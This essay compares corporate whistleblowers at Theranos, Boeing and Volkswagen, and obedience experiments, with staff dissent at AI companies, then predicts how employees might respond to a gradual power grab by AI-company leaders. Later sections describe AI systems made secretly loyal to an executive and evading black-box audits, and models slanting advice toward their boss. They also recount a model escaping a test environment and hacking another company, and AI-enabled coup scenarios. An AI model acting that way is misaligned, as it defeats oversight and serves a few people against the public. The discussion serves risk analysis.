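Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both told the reporter John Carreyrou what they knew about Theranos in 2015, and Cheung also wrote to the federal laboratory regulator that September. They had already left the company, so they could no longer lose their jobs, but they still risked a ruinous lawsuit. Some of their former colleagues had seen the same quality-control checks fail and kept running patients' samples. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director who had approved the tests, knew more than either of them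 and stayed seven months longer.

### An engineer and a factory manager at Boeing

The engineer Curtis Ewbank worked on cockpit systems at Boeing for about five years before leaving in 2015. He had wanted the 737 MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system that calculates an aircraft's speed from other measurements and can reveal that a sensor is faulty. By his account, managers rejected it because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. He returned to Boeing in 2018. After the second crash, he filed an internal ethics complaint and wrote in it that the fear of retaliation was high. In 2020 he wrote to a Senate committee. Published accounts don't mention any outside supporter from when he first objected.

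Ewbank saw managers turn down a safety feature, which companies routinely do, often for good reasons. He did not see anyone lie to the regulator about MCAS. Colleagues who knew everything he knew in 2014 could reasonably have thought the aircraft was safe enough.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had worked at Boeing for about ten years after a 30-year career in the US Navy. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping the production line, because he had seen exhausted employees working out of sequence and parts arriving late. When they met, Pierson said that he had seen the military halt operations over smaller safety problems. By Pierson's account, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

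Pierson took early retirement that August, two months before the first crash. He then wrote to Boeing's chief executive, its board and several federal agencies, and testified to Congress in December 2019. He could have lost his position for speaking up inside Boeing, but he was near the end of his career and presumably had a Navy pension. He had warned about conditions in the factory, but investigators traced the crashes mainly to MCAS and the circumstances around it, and have not attributed them to those conditions.

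### The Volkswagen disclosure of August 2015

On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told the California Air Resources Board that some of the company's diesel cars treated their exhaust differently on the road than on test rollers. His managers had approved a script for hiding this. *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy*, by the FBI agent Dinsmore (2016), identifies him only as a cooperating witness from the engine development department.

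The affidavit does not give his length of service, but he could tell investigators about events in 2006. He briefed Oliver Schmidt fully on the defeat device in July 2015 and had probably known about it for some time. The published documents mention no ally or outside adviser. He risked his job and possibly prosecution. Prosecutors later agreed not to charge him in the United States, but they can hardly have offered him this before they knew about the scheme.

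Two days before the meeting, Schmidt wrote that another manager had said this employee should not come along "so he would not have to consciously lie". This could mean that colleagues already knew the employee found lying difficult, or that he knew the details too well to plead ignorance if the regulators questioned him.

The cooperating witness who spoke to regulators on 19 August may not have been the first to talk. According to a New York Times reconstruction reprinted in the Qatar Tribune, Stuart Johnson, who ran Volkswagen's American emissions-compliance office, approached Alberto Ayala of the California Air Resources Board at a conference on 18 August and admitted that the cars contained a defeat device. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) adds that Johnson said he was disobeying his superiors, and identifies him as the cooperating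 witness. That identification is probably wrong, because the witness worked in a different department and spoke at a different meeting. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the 19 August statement as the first to American regulators, so prosecutors either did not count Johnson's conversation or date it differently.

### Two men with the same job and the same facts

Johnson and Schmidt are unusually comparable. Johnson had been Schmidt's deputy at the compliance office and then succeeded him. On 5 August the two men spent two hours taking Ayala through a binder of technical material that Ayala's staff later judged to be nonsense. Thirteen days later Johnson told Ayala the truth, while Schmidt, according to Dinsmore, was helping to plan how Volkswagen would go on hiding it.

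Schmidt understood the choice, having written to a colleague in April 2014, "It should first be decided whether we are honest". When an employee mentioned the high emissions in an email that May, Schmidt answered "Are you crazy? Recall the email", according to the Department of Justice indictment. Before his sentencing he told the judge that he regretted following talking points that management had approved for him. Prosecutors had not charged Johnson, but *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence in the Diesel Emissions Cheating* (Davies, 2017) reports that the judge called Schmidt a key conspirator and imposed the maximum his plea deal allowed, including a $400,000 fine.

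The two men's job and knowledge can't explain the difference, but their circumstances might. Schmidt had become a deputy to the head of engine development in Germany in March 2015, so his career now depended on people who wanted the concealment to continue. Johnson worked in the United States and would have had to keep facing Ayala if it had continued. Johnson had also complied at first, sitting through the misleading presentation on 5 August before disclosing the deception on 18 August, so a fixed difference in character can't by itself explain why he changed course.

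By mid-August, lying had also become more likely to fail, because Ayala's engineers had already concluded that only a defeat device could explain their measurements, and regulators were threatening to keep the 2016 cars off the market. Another Volkswagen engineer waited until the end of October, after the main scandal had broken, to tell superiors about a separate deception over carbon dioxide emissions, according to a German newspaper report cited by Fortune (2015). Speaking up may still have been dangerous, though. *Whistleblower Sues VW After Being Fired Over Data Deletion Row* (Smith, 2016) reports an employee's claim that Volkswagen dismissed him for trying to stop the deletion of evidence.

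### What people expect to do, and what they do

In an experiment, researchers can count both the people who comply and the people who refuse. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published the most relevant experiment in 2012. An experimenter told students in Amsterdam about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier version had left participants panicking and hallucinating. He then asked each student to write a statement encouraging other students to take part, without mentioning the bad effects.

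The experimenter left the room while the student wrote. According to the education website Vaia, the room had a postbox where students could leave a form telling a research committee that the study was unethical. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what a typical student would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for a typical student | What 149 students did |
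|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused to write it | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Fear of punishment can't explain much of this, because students only had to tick a form to report the study and none had a career at stake. Some may have assumed that the committee would stop the study if it were really dangerous, much as laboratory staff can assume that a director has checked a test. Of the 14 who reported the study, nine had also written the statement as the experimenter asked, so a manager who saw only their work would have thought they were loyal.

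If a company asked its engineers in a survey or interview whether they would report a fraud, most would probably say yes and could mean it, but their answers would not reliably show what they would do. This gap between prediction and conduct also makes people's later accounts of their own behavior unreliable. American prosecutors accuse Heinz-Jakob Neusser, Volkswagen's former development chief, of approving the August script. When he disputed his dismissal in a German court, he said he had recommended full disclosure that July. The minutes did not record this recommendation, and he produced no evidence of it.

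People were more defiant in an earlier experiment, reported in *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010). Participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial, and only 30% followed the orders to the end. They had a victim in front of them, whereas the students in 2012 were deceiving people they would never see suffer. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that contact with a victim helps people refuse.

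### The effect of company

There is better evidence that allies make refusal easier. In one version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, the volunteer sat with two actors posing as fellow teachers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 volunteers went on to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 in the best-known version. Many of those who stopped denied that the actors were the reason. Some were probably right, since about a third of people stopped even when no actor had refused, but most of the difference must have come from the actors' refusals.

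Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) found a similar effect among 600 students in six conditions. Participants disobeyed more often when other rebels were physically nearby and when someone had already opposed the injustice. They also disobeyed more often when the authority made two demanding requests instead of one, perhaps because the second gave them another chance to refuse.

Cheung and Shultz fit this pattern. An ally can confirm that a suspicion is reasonable and makes it harder for a manager to dismiss the complaint as one person's confusion. But the Volkswagen employees who objected in 2006 also had allies, including their own supervisors, and the project went ahead. Allies seem to make people more willing to object, but those people may still not disclose the wrongdoing once a manager has overruled them.

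### Character, fairness and loyalty

In the 2012 experiment, the people who obeyed, refused and reported did not differ significantly in personality. But only 14 people reported, so the experiment could have missed quite large differences. In the 2017 experiments, people who scored low on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of deference to established authority, were more likely to disobey.

Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young proposed in 2013 that whistleblowing involves a conflict between fairness and loyalty. People who put more weight on fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing. Writing an essay about the importance of fairness also made participants more willing to report than writing one about loyalty did. The theory is helpful because it recognizes that people can stay silent out of loyalty, not just cowardice. But most of the evidence concerns what people said they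 would do, which the Amsterdam students show is a poor guide to what people actually do.

Loyalty can also lead people to speak up. Pierson tried hard to get Boeing's own managers to act before he went to anyone else. Loyal employees may speak up or stay quiet, depending partly on whether they are loyal to the current managers, to the company's reputation or to the people who use its products.

### New eyes and cheap exits

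Cheung and Shultz were newcomers, so they had not had years to get used to the Edison's failures. They also had very little invested in Theranos and could start again elsewhere. Newcomers nearly always have both advantages, so we can't tell which one led Cheung and Shultz to refuse. Pierson's case helps a little, because he was not a newcomer. He had learned in the Navy to expect people to stop work when it became unsafe, and he could afford to retire. A standard learned elsewhere may help an employee recognize a problem in much the same way as being new.

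James Liang, who helped design the defeat device, had far more to lose. He had been with Volkswagen for 35 years, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017), and the company was paying the rent on his house in California. The judge thought he had not wanted to give up that life. That plausibly explains why he stayed, but it doesn't fully explain what he did there, because he could have kept his job for a while and worked on something else.

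Professional identity is an even weaker explanation of who refused and who complied. Liang was an engineer like Ewbank, and Schmidt ran the same compliance office as Johnson. Direct contact with victims doesn't explain the difference well at Theranos either, since many people there handled patients' blood and only a few complained. These factors may still matter by making a person uneasy enough to act once an ally or an easy way out appears.

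The six or so famous employees who refused are too few to show how much each factor contributes. If 60% of a laboratory's staff are recent graduates and two people speak out, there is a 36% chance that both will be recent graduates even if youth makes no difference. Measuring the effect of youth would require knowing how many recent graduates stayed quiet, and nobody recorded that at Theranos.

People whose disclosures worked are also more likely to become known. Shultz's anonymous complaint to New York would be forgotten if he had not later spoken to a reporter. People who resign without giving a reason are even harder to count. Several Theranos scientists felt they had to resign over the 2013 launch, and the public knows about them mainly because prosecutors later called one of their colleagues to testify.

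## How staff of AI companies have responded to their leaders' decisions

Staff at AI companies object much more publicly than the engineers at Volkswagen or Boeing did. They sign petitions, publish their resignation letters and argue with their employers on social media, so outsiders can count at least some of the objectors. The decisions they object to are also different. Most have concerned customers, contracts or safety policy, and the companies defended them openly. None of these decisions is evidence of a power grab, but the staff's responses show when AI researchers accept a decision they dislike and what happens when they don't.

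### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began using AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense under Project Maven. Most staff learned of the contract only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

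Google's staff won a weapons pledge, but *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Many of the people who had won the pledge had presumably left by then.

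### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned on 22 November, and most of the board left.

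No other protest at an AI company has had nearly as much support, and this one backed the chief executive against the body with legal authority to oversee him. The staff won, which shows that employees acting together can remove a check on a leader as well as impose one.

The motives of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter demanding Altman's return are hard to separate. Some believed in Altman, as the theory of engaged followership would predict, and others thought the board was wrecking the company without explaining why. The crisis also threatened a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Some may have signed because a missing name is conspicuous once most of a team has added theirs. When they signed, the staff couldn't have known the findings of a law firm's later review, which concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted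 from a breakdown in trust and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Many of the agreements also forbade people to mention them, which made it harder for later employees to find out about the terms before they left. This secrecy helps to explain why the practice lasted for years.

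Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with the provision and his signature, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week, OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from their promises.

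*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic hid similar clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that the clauses had been routine and that the company had never tied them to earned shares and was removing them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories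 who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

Other safety staff left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had more to do, but OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. Kokotajlo estimated that by August about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term risks at OpenAI had left, so fewer people remained inside to object to later decisions.

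### OpenAI's change of corporate form

A non-profit had controlled OpenAI since its founding. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the non-profit would give up control of the business, because investors wanted conventional shares in return for the large sums the company needed. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to hear their objections, and several joined an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan. Nearly all the employees who objected by name had already left the company.

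In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint the board and held about 26% of the company. The former employees got part of what they wanted, but the officials' legal power probably mattered more than the letter.

### Military work in 2026

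In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff at its competitors took Anthropic's side. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. A separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter soon had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March nearly 900 people had signed.

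Despite the letter, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI maintained that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned and said the lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, then supported Anthropic in court against the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

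Speed may have mattered more here than small steps. Google's staff had months to organise in 2018, and the company could end the work quietly by letting a contract expire. OpenAI's staff had hardly begun collecting signatures when their company signed an agreement with the government. To get their way after that, they would have had to persuade it to break the agreement.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

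Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached particular levels of capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now sets non-binding public goals, publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and separately lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take.

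Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had little interest in safety regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Karnofsky (2026), an employee who worked on the new policy, wrote a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the old rules distorted the company's judgement. To avoid a costly pause, staff would constantly have needed to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors.

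Anthropic dropped the commitment in one revision, but thezvi describes a longer retreat in a critical blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that years earlier its employees had given people the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. The previous version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

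In the best-documented exchanges, the employees who spoke publicly defended the change to Anthropic's commitments. Sam Bowman said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, "which is sad", but that the new commitments still had some force. Evan Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now said that he had described the conditions as they stood and had not promised that they would never change. Karnofsky said that staff also debated internally whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments.

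Oliver Habryka, a critic outside the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment the company could not later abandon. Karnofsky could not recall encountering such promises, though he wished the original policy had not given that impression. If Habryka is right, some employees had justified working at Anthropic by pointing to a commitment, then stayed when the company withdrew it. A shifting reference point could explain this, but people also behave this way when they sincerely conclude that a rule was a mistake, and even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable. Anthropic announced and explained the change, so this episode lacks the concealment that showed Volkswagen's engineers knew they were doing wrong.

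### Researchers who see the danger and stay

In July 2026, days after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures, and later more than 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Employees of those two companies therefore showed little independence by signing. Meta's chief scientist showed more, because Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed this way of thinking on the same day.

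Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would be as responsible.

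Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed (blogger paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026), and published a plan to keep building.

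Ethical fading can't explain this, because these people described the danger more bluntly than most outsiders do. They might be excusing themselves by comparison with worse companies, which Bandura would call moral disengagement. Or they may be right that the world is safer with careful people at the frontier of AI. They would stay in either case, so their staying doesn't show which explanation is right. It would be more informative if they said in advance what would make them leave, and then kept to it. The company itself had made a similar commitment, to pause, but withdrew it.

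### What OpenAI's researchers won, and three dismissals

OpenAI's researchers had some success in influencing its leaders in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it welcomes internal debate but bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology.

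On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in more detail. Korbak and Balesni had shared information with outside safety organisations, which they considered part of their jobs, while the company was still writing the rules. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

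A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to control what information gets out, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's or the three employees' account of the dismissals is right. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. Colleagues who don't know exactly which rule the three were dismissed for breaking can't be sure they aren't breaking it too, so the safest response is to stop those conversations. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations.

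### Pay, secrecy and the supply of researchers

Top researchers are scarce, and Curi reports that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives them unusual power over their employers but also a lot to lose, particularly with Anthropic and OpenAI both preparing to sell shares to the public. In September 2026, reports put Anthropic's possible valuation at close to $2 trillion and OpenAI's at more than $1 trillion. An engineer due to receive $4 million in shares over four years would earn about $83,000 for each month of staying, and so would always have a reason to put off resigning. An engineer who had already sold several million dollars' worth of shares could afford to resign immediately.

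Staff at AI companies can find another job more easily than workers in most industries, as Leike's move and Microsoft's offer in 2023 show. That ought to make refusing less frightening than it was for James Liang after decades at Volkswagen. But a researcher who moves to a competitor usually goes on building similar systems, and the old employer can replace them with someone who has fewer objections.

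Secrecy limits what staff can object to. AI companies have a legitimate reason to restrict who knows what, because they have to protect their models from thieves and foreign governments. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of its most important development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such a system could catch an executive who was misusing a model, but it could also identify an employee who was preparing to expose such an executive, so it matters a great deal who receives the alerts.

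The argument that a competitor would do the work anyway is persuasive partly because it is often true. Other companies took over Google's drone work, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But staff at every leading company can use this argument at once, and it would justify almost any decision as long as somebody else might do worse.

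The researchers' power also depends on their companies needing them. According to the July petition, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A threat by 700 people to resign would worry a board much less if AI systems could immediately take over most of their work.

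## What each account predicts if leaders of an AI company seized power step by step

People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers to turn out, officials to process the new orders, and enough of both to decide not to resist. In their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove much of the need for such help. They worried about AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as hacking.

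The heads of an AI company could be among those few people. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar described a company that replaces its employees with AI systems "intensely loyal to a small group of humans". Kastner (2025) set out a takeover month by month in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members guess that, if AI itself does not take over, the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%. Kastner's scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that others can't confidently check those goals, and that one company is far ahead and has a power-hungry chief executive.

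### How AI labour weakens the need for consent

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, describes how this check works on governments. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the people they come from risks being overthrown. Automating their work weakens both restraints.

The staff of an AI company have similar leverage over its leaders. Brookings points out that building anything new takes many people, so a few committed employees can influence what a company develops. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. But leaders control the enormous budgets for training models, and they can replace people who resign.

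AI labour would let leaders replace people faster and would also reduce the number of witnesses. Suppose each person a leader needs has a 9% chance of reporting the plan, roughly the share of students who reported the unethical study in Amsterdam. If they decide independently, a plan that needs 50 people has less than a 1% chance of going unreported, while a plan that needs five has about a 62% chance. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Leaders also choose whom to ask, which probably makes the small plan even less likely to be reported.

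AI systems that replace employees may also favour the boss. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models in 5,757 trials, in which they recommended investments to a fictional company. Their advice shifted towards the personal interests of the executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to favour that person, and they often presented it as objective business advice. This is a reason to doubt that AI employees would restrain an executive by default, as human ones sometimes do, although slanting investment advice is very different from helping with a coup.

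### An imaginary company

This section uses a hypothetical AI company whose leaders gain power in five stages, each with a respectable reason. The predictions below are inferences from how each theory explains other cases, and nobody has tested them on a real power grab. The remarks in the table are invented.

| Account | How an employee might explain going along | When objections should peak |
|---|---|---|
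| Normalization of deviance | "It's last quarter's exception plus one more team." | At the first exception |
| Ethical fading | "It's only an access request." | When someone describes the act in moral terms |
| Institutionalized corruption | "That's how executive projects work here." | Before newcomers have settled in |
| Goal pressure | "A full review would cost us three weeks." | When a deadline first forces a choice |
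| Obedience | "The chief executive signed it off." | When another authority forbids it |
| Engaged followership | "Better us than a company that doesn't care." | When leaders seem to betray the mission |

### Tighter internal secrecy

After discovering a spy, the company splits its research into closed projects under a rule that managers call "need to know". Nearly everyone notices, because they can no longer open documents they used to read.

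If normalization explains their behavior, longer-serving staff would object, hear a sensible explanation and come to see the restriction as normal. With ethical fading, they would discuss it only as a matter of information security, and under goal pressure they would complain only about the time it wastes. Obedient staff would follow the rule because security managers issued it, while committed followers would defend it as protection for the mission. If secrecy later became part of a corrupt routine, newcomers would never have worked without it. Few people would resign over the restriction.

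Staff would behave in much the same way if the leaders only wanted to stop spies, so their compliance reveals little about the leaders' aims. But closed projects make it harder for employees to object later, because they can't see other people's work or compare notes with colleagues. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on a successful staff campaign using internal Slack messages. Employees can't discuss a decision in such messages if they don't know about it. A useful warning sign, as at Theranos, is how managers react when employees try to combine what they know.

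### Special access for leaders

A power grab could start with the chief executive and a few trusted researchers getting the company's newest model months before anyone else, without the usual restrictions or logs, and calling it "early access". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical power grab that starts in almost the same way, with a small group that eventually uses its privileged access for personal ends.

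If a leader asked for chosen researchers to get special access to a model, only those researchers and the people who manage permissions would know. An obedient engineer would grant the access because of who asked, perhaps after requesting the instruction in writing. An engineer who no longer notices the moral question would treat the request as routine and grant it. Normalization requires a precedent, such as unrestricted access for safety testers, that makes the new exception look small. Under institutionalization, the exception becomes permanent once people plan their work around it. Goal pressure matters only if the model helps someone meet a target.

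Engaged followership predicts that the chosen researchers would show more initiative, because they would feel trusted and suggest further uses without waiting for instructions. The researchers most likely to leave would be those who were passed over, and their colleagues could easily dismiss their complaints as resentment.

In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive needs even less help from the staff. He claims to be running a secret investigation into insider threats and asks a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams for the permissions he still lacks. An AI system that never refuses him does the rest of the work. These employees think they are helping to catch spies, so they have no wrongdoing to excuse to themselves. At most they could have asked why the investigation required switching off some of the monitoring.

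### Exemption from review

The leaders next exempt their own systems from the safety review that every other model has to pass, calling the systems "out of scope". The reviewers are most likely to notice, because these systems are missing from their list.

Goal pressure explains the most here. A rival is about to launch something, the review takes weeks, and a reviewer who protests is told there is no time. The reviewer may complain once and then give up. But if goal pressure is the cause, the exemption from review should end when the pressure does. If the exemption is still in place six months after the launch, the deadline was probably an excuse.

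Normalization predicts a series of signed waivers, each slightly broader than the last. Institutionalization also predicts that staff will share an excuse, perhaps that reviewers leak, and that new reviewers will never learn these systems were once on the list. A reviewer who no longer sees the moral question will argue about the definition of "scope". An obedient reviewer will want a senior signature and feel less responsible after getting it.

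Engaged followership predicts a split between reviewers who joined to make AI safe and colleagues devoted to the chief executive. The reviewers should object most strongly and may resign, while the colleagues should come to see them as obstacles. Each resignation leaves a more compliant team, so the next exemption meets less resistance even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

### Systems made loyal to individuals

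The company's AI systems now begin to serve its chief executive personally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Possible beneficiaries include executives at AI companies. The paper also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released product can favour one person's views, though it doesn't show that anyone deliberately made the model loyal to that person.

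A company could do this fairly openly. Kastner suggests that a chief executive could change the document that sets out how the models should behave so that it resolves conflicts in his favour, then publish only a summary. Normalization could lead staff to accept such changes. For example, one draft might have the model defer to "company leadership" in a security emergency, a later one might remove the emergency condition, and a third might replace "company leadership" with "the chief executive". Staff who considered only the wording would describe these changes as "resolving ambiguity".

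If someone plants the loyalty secretly, normalization can't explain that person's conduct, just as it couldn't explain the hidden defeat device. Goal pressure is also a poor explanation, since no ordinary product target requires a model to be loyal to one person. Obedience and followership remain possible. An obedient engineer would do the minimum, while a believer would look for ways to make the loyalty last. Institutionalized corruption would require a group that shares the secret and its excuse, and assembling that group is risky. An employee who received the request without warning might resign or report it, which gives a cautious leader a strong reason to use AI instead.

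Others might not notice at all. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers had trained to be secretly loyal to someone. Auditors who could only test the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served. Checks on the training data reliably found the tampered examples. The people best placed to notice are therefore those who see that data, yet *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that companies may underestimate threats from insiders in the later phases of training. It also says that current models cannot yet scheme independently for a hidden master, but may soon be able to.

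### Open defiance of outside authority

Finally, a court orders the company to admit inspectors, and the company refuses. Everybody hears about it. The leaders say they are "protecting the mission from politics".

The obedience account predicts that employees would suddenly stop cooperating when authorities conflict. In one of Milgram's versions, two experimenters gave contradictory instructions, and none of the 20 participants continued to the highest shock. A court order could have a similar effect on employees who regard the court as an authority over them. Ethical fading should also become harder to sustain once newspapers describe the company's refusal to obey the order as an attack on the law.

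Normalization in the loose sense predicts little reaction, because the company has already ignored smaller requests. In Vaughan's strict sense it no longer applies, since staff can hardly believe that the rules permit what a court has just forbidden. Institutionalized corruption predicts that staff would find an excuse, such as the claim that every rival defies regulators too. Under goal pressure, people would see the problem but stay because they feared missing a launch or losing their shares. Followership predicts that some staff would resign in public while others would actively support the leader.

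But defying a government isn't always a sign of a power grab. The Trump administration threatened to use a wartime production law to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Platformer reported, and staff at rival companies supported Anthropic's refusal. Anyone who admired that refusal could see the imaginary company's refusal as equally principled. It would help to ask whether a company is resisting a demand to use its systems on other people or a demand to let outsiders inspect them, and whether it obeys the courts when it loses. This test is an inference from comparing the two situations.

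The leaders may never defy anyone openly. In Kastner's scenario, the AI systems are already loyal to the chief executive when the government sets up an oversight committee. He sits on the committee, appears to accept its authority and gets his way through the AI systems the committee relies on.

### Where the predictions conflict

Engaged followership predicts that staff will work willingly until they conclude that their leaders have betrayed the mission, and then revolt. Normalization predicts that they will never reach that conclusion, because their idea of the mission will change as the company does.

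The known cases don't show which account is right. OpenAI's staff mobilised within days in 2023, so a sudden revolt is possible, but they did it to support their chief executive. The narrower objections at Volkswagen in 2013 look more like normalization. A leader who gives a mission-related reason for each step could also indefinitely delay the point at which employees feel betrayed, and then both accounts would predict that employees stay quiet.

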